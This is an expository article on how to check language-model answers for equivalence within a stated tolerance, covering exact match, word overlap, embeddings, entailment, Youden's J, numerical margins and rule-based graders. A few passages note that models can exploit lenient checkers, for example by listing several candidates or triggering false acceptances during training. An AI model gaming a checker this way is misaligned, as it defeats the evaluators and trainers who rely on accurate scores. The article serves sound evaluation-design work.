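# Checking language-model outputs for equivalence within a stated tolerance

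## Why exact matching fails and what a tolerant check has to decide

Two correct replies from a language model to the same prompt rarely match word for word. Exact matching, the simplest way to check a reply, can therefore reject correct replies, because it accepts only the same string as a known correct answer. For a tolerant check, the developer first specifies which differences to ignore, and the check accepts every reply that differs from the known answer only in those ways. Developers use tolerant checks to score models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and to reward models during training. Some computer networks also use them so that separate machines can agree on one result.

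Suppose the question is "How high is Mount Everest?" and the reference answer is "8,849 metres". A model might give any of these five outputs.

| Output | Exact match | Word overlap (0 to 1) | Would a user accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,849 metres | accepts | 1.00 | yes |
| It rises 8,849 metres above sea level | rejects | 0.44 | yes |
| 8.849 km | rejects | 0.50 | yes |
| 8,848 metres | rejects | 0.50 | depends on the user |
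| 8,849 feet | rejects | 0.50 | no |

Exact matching rejects two answers that any user would accept. Users would disagree about 8,848 metres, the height in older atlases, which is accurate enough for a pub quiz but not for a surveyor. Word overlap, a common softer score, ranks the answer in feet above a correct sentence, even though the answer in feet is wrong by a factor of more than three.

The *candidate answer* is the output being checked, and the *reference answer* is the one taken as correct. A *checker* gives the verdict. It can be a *rule-based checker*, a program that compares answers by fixed string, numerical or symbolic rules, or a *judge*, a language model that decides whether an answer is acceptable or two answers are equivalent. A *validator* is a participant in a system who accepts or rejects another participant's output, often by using a judge. The *tolerance* is the stated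 rule for which differences between two answers the checker allows. A *margin* is a tolerance for numbers, given as an absolute or relative distance.

A tolerance can be a few lines of plain English. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reprints a grading prompt for science-olympiad problems that tells the judge to accept an equivalent algebraic expression, another name for the same compound, a value that agrees after unit conversion, and a number that matches when rounded to one decimal place, so 6.69 counts as 6.7. Applied to Everest, that prompt should accept the answer in kilometres and reject both the answer in feet and 8,848. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle*, the documentation of a blockchain whose programs can call language models, gives an example in which two price readings agree if they are within 2% of each other. That margin would accept 8,848 and every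 other whole number from 8,673 to 9,025. Both rules suit their original uses, because a price can change between readings while the answer to an olympiad problem stays fixed.

The tolerance is often set in code without being stated as a choice. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes its tolerance unusually explicitly. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, it counts 64, 64.0 and 64.00 as the same answer. On the harder MATH benchmark, it counts different typesettings of the fraction 1/2 as the same answer but 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, and it acknowledges that this strictness may mislabel equivalent forms.

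### From copied spans to free text

Exact match became established in a setting where it made sense. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD*, a reading test of 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to every question was a span of text that a crowdworker had highlighted in the passage, so a system only had to pick out the right span. For example, it should return "gravity" when asked what causes precipitation to fall. The researchers said one advantage of this format was that spans are easier to evaluate than free-form answers.

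They scored systems in two ways, both ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of candidates identical to one of the reference answers. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit and equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate. The Everest sentence has seven words, two of them in the reference, so P is 2/7, R is 1 and F1 is 0.44. "8,849 feet" shares one of its two words with the reference and gets 0.50. The answer in kilometres also gets 0.50, but only because removing punctuation turns both 8.849 and 8,849 into 8849.

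Exact match was strict even on the kind of task it was meant for. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against the others', people got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

Exact matching became less reliable when models began to write answers instead of copying them from a text. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) took 301 questions from a popular benchmark, collected answers from 12 systems, and judged all 1,490 distinct answers by hand. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of that period, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. These scores are dated, and their size matters less than how unevenly exact match penalized the systems. InstructGPT gained 58.8 points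 under human judgment, while an older system that extracted spans of text gained only 12.9. When the researchers put 64 sample questions and answers in InstructGPT's prompt, its exact-match score rose by 21 points but its human score rose by only 4, so most of the apparent improvement was probably the model learning the style of the reference answers. With those samples, it ranked first under human judgment, ahead of the system that had led on exact match.

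*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found a similar change in ranking among five systems on one dataset, where string matching placed Bing Chat above GPT-4 but human judges placed GPT-4 higher. On a second dataset, the two methods ranked all five systems identically. Exact-match scores alone are therefore not enough to tell whether human judges would rank the systems the same way.

Of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected, Kamalloo and colleagues attributed 50.3% to paraphrase. Another 20.6% answered questions with many valid answers, only a few of which the benchmark listed, and 15.0% were more or less precise than the reference ("1960" for "July 4, 1960"). About 14% resulted from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers, and a better string comparison cannot correct a wrong reference.

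Scoring by word overlap does not solve the problem. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the pair "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same in context but score zero because they share no words. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, gathered more than 23,000 human judgments of answer pairs and identified two deeper faults in F1, a measure of word overlap. It falsely suggests degrees of correctness, and it ignores the question. The Everest table shows both faults. An answer in feet does not become half right by sharing words with the reference answer, and only the question makes the unit matter more than the words "above sea level".

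Accepting any output that contains the reference would admit the Everest sentence, but it would also admit "It is a myth that Everest is 8,849 metres high". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that string matching errs in both directions for similar reasons, and gives "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" as an example of harmless variation. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, tried the containment rule on several question-answering datasets and found that it still severely underrated models. They also tried BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of word meaning instead of the words. Their results show that a checker can get the total roughly right and the individual answers wrong. On one dataset, BERTScore put the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 63.0%, nearer to the human figure than the 42.3% from containment, but it agreed less with the human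 majority on individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.28 for BERTScore and 0.52 for containment.

More elaborate rules help, but unevenly. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found that four rule-based checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference.

Exact match is still useful. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka recommends it wherever the expected answer has one canonical form, such as the label "positive" or "negative". He adds that any clean-up, such as ignoring capitalization, should follow from the task, and that evaluators should not adjust it after seeing the model's mistakes.

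### Three uses, and what a wrong verdict costs in each

When the check scores a model, a wrong verdict makes the score less accurate. One wrong verdict in a thousand hardly matters, but if the check is wrong more often for one model than for another, it can rank the worse model first, and people who rely on the leaderboard will then choose that model.

When a checker's verdicts are used as rewards in training, its errors affect what the model learns. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to improve reasoning, the model produces several answers to a problem, a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If the checker marks "0.5" wrong because the reference says "1/2", training makes a correct solution less likely. *TinyV* (2025) reports that such false rejections are common with rule-based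 checkers, mainly when the answer or the reference contains natural language, and that they mislead and slow training. False acceptances can be worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may halt its progress or make it collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start. Such errors are called *systematic errors* because they depend on a recognisable property of the answer, such as its format, rather than on chance.

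The remaining use is checking agreement between independent machines. This needs a tolerance even when every machine runs the same model, because the model's output can vary with randomness switched off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and getting 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The texts differed because the server groups requests into batches, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. Specially written routines made all 1,000 texts the same, but this remedy works only if every machine runs the same model on closely controlled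 software.

GenLayer's network allows outputs to vary and checks whether they are equivalent. One machine, the *leader*, proposes a result. Validators have no reference answer, so they usually test the result by redoing the task and comparing. If a majority accepts, the program can store the leader's result. If a majority rejects, the network appoints another leader and tries again. If the validators never agree, the transaction ends as undetermined and changes nothing. Wrongly rejecting a result therefore delays the transaction or, at worst, leaves it undetermined, but wrongly accepting one stores a false result that may determine who gets paid.

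### The two error rates and J

These mistakes have such different consequences that a single count of them is not enough. Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 answers, 600 of which are correct.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| All answers | 610 | 390 | 1,000 |

The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, here 30 of 600, or 5%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 40 of 400, or 10%. Much of the literature calls these the false negative and false positive rates. The *discrimination index* J, or Youden's index, is 1 minus the sum of these two rates, here 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that accepts everything has a false acceptance rate of 100% and a J of 0, and one that decides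 by coin toss also has a J of 0. A negative J means that the checker accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

The checker accepted 610 of 1,000 answers, which puts the model's accuracy at 61%, close to the true 60%. But 70 of its verdicts were wrong. It accepted 40 wrong answers and rejected 30 correct ones, and these errors largely offset each other in the total. In training, the 40 wrong answers would have been rewarded.

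The closeness is also partly luck. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the relation:

reported accuracy = J × true accuracy + false acceptance rate

Here that is 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.61. The measured and true accuracies are equal only when the true accuracy is the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of both error rates, which for this checker is two thirds. Models below that point get scores that are too high, and models above it get scores that are too low, so a true accuracy of 20% would be measured as 27% and one of 90% as 86.5%. The real gap of 70 points shrinks to 59.5, which is 0.85 times 70. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) give this shrinkage as their main reason for choosing judges by J, because J is exactly the fraction of a true difference that remains in the measured difference when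 the error rates are the same for both models.

Collot and colleagues also show how plain accuracy misleads in that choice. They compared two judges on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which broke a safety policy. The first judge caught 63 of the 83 and the second caught only 47. The second still had higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless outputs. J, which does not depend on the proportion of harmless outputs, was higher for the first judge, 0.61 to 0.49.

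Anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true accuracy, by subtracting the false acceptance rate from the reported accuracy and dividing by J. In the example, (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.60. The rates have to be estimated from answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with 30% false acceptance and 10% false rejection may need about 200 labelled answers to narrow the corrected figure to an interval less than ten points wide. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the estimated rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a judge whose J on biology questions was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. On those questions, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher, with high apparent confidence.

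J also matters in training, where it is the probability that a correct answer is rewarded (1 minus the false rejection rate) minus the probability that a wrong answer is rewarded (the false acceptance rate). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives from this that a model learns when J is above 0, drifts when it is 0 and gets steadily worse when it is below 0. In runs on Python programming tasks with errors injected at chosen rates, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The theory also predicts that when J is above 0, noise only delays learning, but a delay can still lower the score at the end of a finite training run. At a J of 0.3, Gupta and Joshi list scores of 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, against 20.8 with a clean checker, so two checkers with equal J can do unequal harm. The theory assumes that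 errors occur at random within each class of answer, which is not true of systematic errors.

The same arithmetic works on the Everest table. If 8,848 metres is a wrong answer, exact matching accepted one of three correct outputs and neither of the two wrong ones, so J is 0.33. If 8,848 is close enough, it accepted one of four correct outputs, and J falls to 0.25. The checker's five verdicts are the same in both cases, so its error rates can't be measured until someone decides which answers count as equivalent.

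## What it means for two answers to be equivalent for a task

Two answers are *equivalent for a task* if no difference between them matters for the task. The same pair can therefore be equivalent for one question and not for another. Bulian and colleagues give the example of a question about which types of teachers are retiring the most. "Secondary school" is as good an answer as "secondary school teachers" because the question already mentions teachers. The date can also matter. "February 2022" and "4 months ago" agree as answers to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022.

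Two answers can be equivalent for a task without being the same string. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, distinguish between having the same words, the same grammar and the same meaning. "Paris is the capital of France" shares its grammar with "Berlin is the capital of France" and its meaning with "France's capital is Paris". Equivalence for a task usually depends on meaning, but it can be looser or stricter. If someone asks for any prime number below 10, 3 and 7 serve equally well even though they are different numbers. If a program needs digits, "12" works and "twelve" doesn't, even though they mean the same thing.

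Two answers can be very similar without being equivalent. "The link expires after 10 minutes" and "The link expires after 10 hours" differ in one word, but the second deadline is 60 times as long as the first, and the deadline is all the reader needs to know.

Two answers can be equivalent without being correct, because equivalence depends on how they compare with each other, not with the facts. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Sydney" are equivalent, but both are wrong. A checker that compares a candidate with a reference therefore passes on any error in the reference. Validators without a reference can establish only that they got the same answer, which also happens when they all make the same mistake.

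### Scores that measure similarity

An *embedding model* turns a text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The cosine similarity of two texts is close to 1 when their arrows point in nearly the same direction. This makes for a simple check, since a developer only has to choose a threshold and accept every pair that scores above it.

A small change in wording can reverse the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similarity score of 0.96 for two long sentences about grant funding, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Negating one of the sentences raises the score to 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the harmless rewording also accepts the contradiction. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports scores between 0.80 and 0.96, depending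 on the embedding model, for the medical report phrases "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour".

Numbers cause similar problems. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on retrieval that depended on numerical details. Average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5, and the models did no better than guessing on four-digit integers. The suggested explanation is that training rewards these models for capturing the general meaning of a sentence or paragraph, which a single number barely affects.

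Embeddings do much better on ordinary variation. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested several methods of grouping answers by meaning against groups made by people. Pairwise agreement with the human groups was 0.79 to 0.82 for an embedding method and 0.80 to 0.84 for a language model. These averages are a poor measure of how well the methods handle negations and changed numbers, which may be rare in the test data and are the differences a tolerance check most often has to catch.

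### Why a margin is not an equivalence relation

In mathematics, an equivalence relation is reflexive (everything is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A), and transitive (if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C). Such a relation sorts answers into groups, with each answer in exactly one group.

Matching within a numerical margin is not transitive. With a margin of 2%, 100 matches 101.5 and 101.5 matches 103, but 100 does not match 103 because they are about 3% apart, so there is no single correct way to group the three numbers. Kuhn and colleagues use a common grouping method that compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group, which is safe only if matching is transitive. Applied to these numbers, the method can give three different results, depending on the order in which it processes them.

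| Order in which the answers arrive | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| 100, 101.5, 103 | 100 and 101.5; 103 alone |
| 101.5, 100, 103 | all three together |
| 103, 101.5, 100 | 103 and 101.5; 100 alone |

The order can also decide a vote. If the leader proposes 101.5, validators that obtained 100 and 103 will both accept it. If the leader proposes 100, the validator with 103 will reject it, even though the three machines produced the same numbers.

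One way to remove the dependence on order is to link every matching pair and treat all connected answers as one group. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) does this with text answers. With numbers, the links can form chains, so 100, 101.5, 103, 104.5 and 106 would all end up in one group even though the first and last are 6% apart.

Chains can also form over time. If a program compares each new price with the last one it accepted, it will accept a 2% rise every time, and after 35 such rises the price will have almost exactly doubled. Comparing each price with a fixed starting value prevents this drift, but the program will then reject real changes too, so someone has to decide when to reset the starting value.

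Rounding restores transitivity but can separate numbers that are nearly equal. In the science-olympiad prompt, two numbers match if they round to the same first decimal place, so each number belongs to one fixed group. Under this rule, 6.649 and 6.651 fall into different groups, while 6.651 and 6.749, which are 49 times as far apart, match. Any rule that sorts a continuous scale into separate groups has such boundaries, so a developer has to choose between boundaries that separate close values and chains of matches that connect distant ones.

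Language models that compare texts can show the same pattern. *TrustJudge* (2025) calls a judge inconsistent if it declares A tied with B and B tied with C but prefers either A or C over the other. If "tied" means "too close to call", we should expect this from any judge with a tolerance, and it need not be a mistake. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their text classifier sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so their groups could depend on the order of the answers. They report no noticeable problem with the short answers they studied.

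A relative margin can also be asymmetric if the difference is divided by the reference value. The numbers 100 and 102.02 differ by 2.02, which is 2.02% of 100 but 1.98% of 102.02. With a 2% margin, a candidate of 100 passes against a reference of 102.02, but the check fails if the two values are swapped.

*PEP 485* (Barker, 2015) proposed adding a function to Python's standard library to test whether two numbers are close. In a mailing-list exchange with Moore (2015), Barker argued that a symmetric test suits checking whether two values are close to each other, and an asymmetric test suits checking whether a value is close enough to a known, expected value. Barker added that the choice makes no difference in most cases. That is right at a tolerance of 2%. If the smaller value is 100, dividing the difference by the smaller value gives a different result from dividing by the larger only when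 the larger value is between 102 and about 102.04. At 50%, the results differ whenever the larger value is between 150 and 200. A validator without a reference has no expected value to divide by, so its tolerance has to specify a denominator or use a symmetric formula.

### Equivalent to the reference or better

Asymmetry can also be deliberate. Bulian and colleagues, whose 23,000 human judgments exposed the faults of word overlap, asked whether the candidate would be a good answer in place of the reference, rather than whether the two were the same. By their definition, the candidate must contain at least the relevant information in the reference, without adding anything misleading or excessive superfluous detail. A candidate that adds something useful, or leaves out something misleading in the reference, gets full credit.

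The direction of the comparison matters. When the question was what is typical of Southern California's weather besides sunny days, "infrequent rain" could replace "rain", but not the reverse. When the question was which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, raters accepted the candidate answer "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" although the reference was only "HIV/AIDS". If the two answers were swapped, the candidate would omit half of the reference.

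The raters saw the question, a passage from Wikipedia, the reference and the candidate, and answered up to four yes-or-no questions. The researchers kept the word "equivalence" out of these questions because people might interpret it differently. The raters judged 55% of the pairs that were not exact matches to be equivalent. Two randomly chosen ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time, so people can apply the definition consistently, at least to short answers taken from a text.

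Bulian and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict the ratings. It was right on 89.7% of test examples, compared with 84.6% for a version that treated the two answers symmetrically. The five-point gap roughly measures how much the direction of comparison matters in their data.

The definition works when one answer is the reference. It suits validators less well because the verdict could depend on which machine happened to be the leader. It also can't sort answers into groups, because many small, harmless additions may add up to an excessive one.

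### Entailment in both directions

If neither answer is the reference, a natural test is whether the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) defines two answers as equivalent if one is true if and only if the other is true, and proves that this relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Taken literally, however, this definition makes "Rome" and "Berlin" equivalent answers to a question about the capital of France, because both are false.

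*Entailment* is a stronger condition. One statement entails another if the second follows logically from the first, and two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use two-way entailment to find questions on which a model is making up its answers. They sample ten answers to a question and ask a language model, for each pair they compare, whether the first answer entails the second and whether the second entails the first. Answers that entail each other go into one group. Then they calculate the *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over different meanings:

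semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced the measure, give an example in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, but drops to 0.33 if the two Paris answers are grouped together. The lower value better reflects the model's 0.9 probability of answering Paris.

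Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from around 2023, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, gave a correct answer a better confidence score than a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy calculated from the wording. The method can't detect errors that a model makes consistently, because ten versions of the same wrong answer, such as "Sydney", form a single group with an entropy of zero.

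Two-way entailment is often too strict because it treats every difference in information as relevant. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives a similar example, in which two correct descriptions of mammals fail the test because one adds "like humans and dogs". It recommends cosine similarity, which tolerates such additions but also overlooks negations.

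Another remedy is to accept entailment in one direction. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) uses the higher of the two entailment scores, on the grounds that an answer with extra information can still contain the same relevant content. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues accept a pair if at least one answer entails the other and neither contradicts the other. The looser test is no longer transitive. "1 October 1998" matches "1998", which matches "3 March 1998", but the two full dates contradict each other.

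### Hard cases

The definitions agree on most pairs of answers, so the useful test cases are the pairs on which they disagree. In the table, "one-way" is the looser test that Farquhar and colleagues use for biographies, and "equivalent or better" is Bulian and colleagues' definition.

| Reference | Candidate | Two-way entailment | One-way | Equivalent or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + π | 1 + 3.14 | rejects | rejects | depends on the question |
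| 1998 | 1 October 1998 (true) | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 1998 | 3 March 1998 (false) | rejects | accepts | rejects, if the rater knows the date |
| Paris | I guess Paris | depends on the hedge | depends on the hedge | depends on the hedge |
| Canberra | Canberra or Sydney | rejects | accepts | rejects |

In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out that 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π are not equivalent in a problem that asks for an exact result, but can be in an applied problem where a rounded π is expected. Their values differ by about 0.04%, which is well within most tolerances. Similarly, if the reference is "6.79 Nm", a bare "6.79" is acceptable only when the question has already asked for newton metres. The two answers alone don't show which convention applies, so Zhao and colleagues have their system learn such conventions from its past errors.

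Both candidate dates are more specific than "1998" and consistent with it, so comparing them with the reference cannot show that one of them is false. Bulian and colleagues found that their trained model generally accepts more specific answers, even though a model that writes its own answers may have invented the extra detail. Their definition forbids misleading additions, but enforcing it requires a source of facts beyond the reference. A false addition is easier to catch when it contradicts the reference.

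Whether a hedge matters depends on what the answer is for. The grouping prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the model to ignore expressions of uncertainty, and its example groups "I guess Paris is the capital of France" with the plain statement. That works for checking which city the model named. If a patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, "yes" and "I guess so" should probably lead to different actions, so a checker should put them in different groups.

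A list that contains the right item passes the one-way test, because "the capital is Canberra" logically entails "the capital is Canberra or Sydney". A model could therefore pass by naming every large city in Australia. A rule that accepts any output containing the reference has the same weakness. But rejecting all lists would also be wrong. The answer about HIV/AIDS and medication was a list, and raters accepted it because both items were right. The tolerance has to specify whether the question calls for one answer and how to treat a candidate that gives several.

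Quiz organisers have to rule on answers like these, and *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) takes its rubrics for judging answers from the trivia community. Written rules settle many cases but leave some open. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 remaining disagreements between their system and the benchmark labels, and attributed 27 to system errors and 53 to faulty labels or ambiguity.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

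Some pairs of answers have no single correct verdict, even for a careful person. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. One rater can find several verdicts reasonable, whereas in ordinary disagreement each rater is sure of a different verdict. This can happen because context is missing (ambiguity) or because the instructions leave a term such as "toxic" undefined (vagueness). "Equivalent" is also vague until a tolerance defines it.

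Most rating tasks force people to choose one verdict, which discards information. Suppose 100 people judge whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" are equivalent. Twenty think only "yes" is reasonable, 50 think only "no" is, and 30 think both are. If those 30 split evenly when forced to choose, the count is 35 to 65. The count would be the same if 35 people thought only "yes" was reasonable and 65 thought only "no" was. A developer who wants to accept every pair for which at least half of the raters find "yes" reasonable should accept this pair in the first case, where 50 do, and reject it in the second, where 35 do. Guerdan and colleagues prove, within their model of how people rate, that the full opinions can be recovered only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several verdicts seem reasonable.

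Models differ in how they choose a verdict when more than one is reasonable, and this matters for choosing a judge. On a task about the fluency of summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated that a model that had chosen the negative verdict would also have allowed the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing full sets of reasonable verdicts. The human data were partly simulated because the existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about which other verdicts the raters would have allowed.

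A checker's error rates can't be settled until someone decides how to label such pairs, as with the Everest answer of 8,848 metres. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where that is impossible, raters can mark every verdict they consider reasonable. If forced-choice ratings already exist, collecting both a forced choice and all reasonable verdicts for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in the paper's experiments. Guerdan and colleagues leave the treatment of unclear cases to whoever uses the verdicts. A program that releases a payment might reject every "maybe", while a benchmark could report its scores with those pairs counted as equivalent and again as not equivalent.

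## Rule-based comparison and numerical margins

If a developer can write a tolerance as fixed rules, an ordinary program can enforce it without a language model. The program takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and the developer can test it on thousands of invented answers before anyone relies on it. But its rules also apply to answers the developer didn't anticipate, and may misjudge them.

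### From a reply to a verdict

Most rule-based checkers work in roughly five steps. Suppose the task is to find a tank's volume, the reference answer is "3/4 m³", and the model's reply ends "so the tank holds 749.9 L".

| Step | What the program does | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | finds the final answer in the reply | 749.9 L |
| Normalise | removes differences of notation and converts units | 0.7499 m³ |
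| Compare strings | accepts identical text | no match |
| Compare numbers | accepts values within the margin | 0.013% apart, so a margin of 1% accepts and one of 0.01% doesn't |
| Compare symbolically | accepts expressions that algebra shows to be equal | no match, if the program gets this far |

Unless the prompt prescribes a format, a grader has to guess which part of a reply is the final answer. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of the calculations that hospital physicists make for radiation treatment and imaging, requires models to put the final value and its unit in a LaTeX box. The grader reads the last box. If there is none, it tries the last line that begins with "answer", then the last equation, then the last number. It fails any reply that gives a range or a list of alternatives, so a model can't pass by hedging. A trial run on four models still exposed three faults in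 how the grader read answers. Formats that earlier versions misread, such as "cGy MU⁻¹" for "cGy/MU", are now permanent test cases.

A developer may also wrongly assume that the checker extracts the answer. Of the four checkers Xin audited, three returned verdicts on boxed answers, and they accepted 0%, 8% and 75% of the correct ones. Xin doesn't count these rejections as faults, because some of the programs only compare answers and leave extraction to other code. A developer who skips that code will still get wrong scores.

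Normalisation removes spaces, final full stops, currency signs and thousands separators. It can also destroy information. In the Everest example, removing punctuation turned both 8.849 and 8,849 into 8849. A comma is a thousands separator in English and a decimal point in German, so "1,250" can mean two numbers that differ by a factor of 1,000.

Symbolic comparison handles answers that are not single numbers. To compare (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1, a program subtracts the second expression from the first and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. No program can do this for every expression, and some attempts run for a very long time, so Xin stopped each comparison after five seconds.

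Checkers usually stop at the first step that accepts an answer, so adding a step can lower the false rejection rate but never the false acceptance rate. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) describes a scorer for IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. The scorer tries exact matching, then a fuzzy comparison of words that accepts scores of at least 0.72, and then a comparison of the numbers in the two answers. By that description, "Rs. 6,500 crore" should pass against a reference of "Rs. 5,500 crore", because the pair's fuzzy score is above 0.9 and the scorer never compares the numbers. The number comparison, by contrast, is too strict, because it requires the two sets of numbers to be identical. A correct reply that includes intermediate results fails that step, even though models were prompted to show their calculations.

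### Writing a margin

Let x be the candidate and r the reference. A margin can take four common forms, where a is a fixed distance and t is a fraction such as 0.01.

| Margin | Accepts if |
|---|---|
| Absolute | \|x − r\| ≤ a |
| Relative | \|x − r\| ≤ t × \|r\| |
| Combined, larger of the two | \|x − r\| ≤ max(a, t × \|r\|) |
| Combined, sum | \|x − r\| ≤ a + t × \|r\| |

An absolute margin works when the answers are of similar size, such as times of day to the nearest minute, but fails when they differ greatly in scale. *QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 350 chemistry calculations, includes a problem whose answer is 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷. One model answered 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴, which is almost 1,000 times too large. The difference is less than 10⁻²³, so the answer would pass under any absolute margin in everyday use.

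A relative margin rejects that answer but fails when the reference is zero. Any percentage of zero is zero, so the checker would reject 0.00000000000000001, a typical rounding error in computer arithmetic.

A combined margin uses the absolute part near zero and the relative part elsewhere. If the margin is the larger of the two parts, with a = 0.001 and t = 0.01, it switches from absolute to relative at a reference value of 0.1. The function Barker proposed for Python also takes the larger part, but its absolute part is zero by default, so the developer has to set a nonzero value before comparing anything with zero. NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, adds the two parts and sets a to 10⁻⁸ by default. That default would accept the chemistry answer that is almost 1,000 times too large. The absolute part should be smaller than any difference that matters for the quantity in question,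 so no single default suits every quantity.

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessBench*, a benchmark of wireless-network engineering, handle zero by putting a floor under the denominator:

relative error = |x − r| / max(|r|, δ)

Here δ is a small constant. Requiring this error to be at most t is the same as using a combined margin with a = t × δ. If δ were 10⁻⁹ and t were 1%, the check would accept only values within 10⁻¹¹ of a zero reference. The constant prevents division by zero but adds almost no tolerance there.

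The program should check units before it applies the margin. Tong and colleagues give no credit for a wrong unit, however close the number. For example, "30 dBm" is a power of one watt, while "30 dB" is a ratio of 1,000, so the two answers are not equivalent even though the numbers match. Nusrat's grader converts between compatible units but treats the gray and the sievert as incompatible. Both are joules per kilogram, but the gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs, and the sievert weights that energy by the biological harm it can do. In tests with correct values, the grader accepted all 7,334 answers in an equivalent unit and rejected all 8,234 in an incompatible one.

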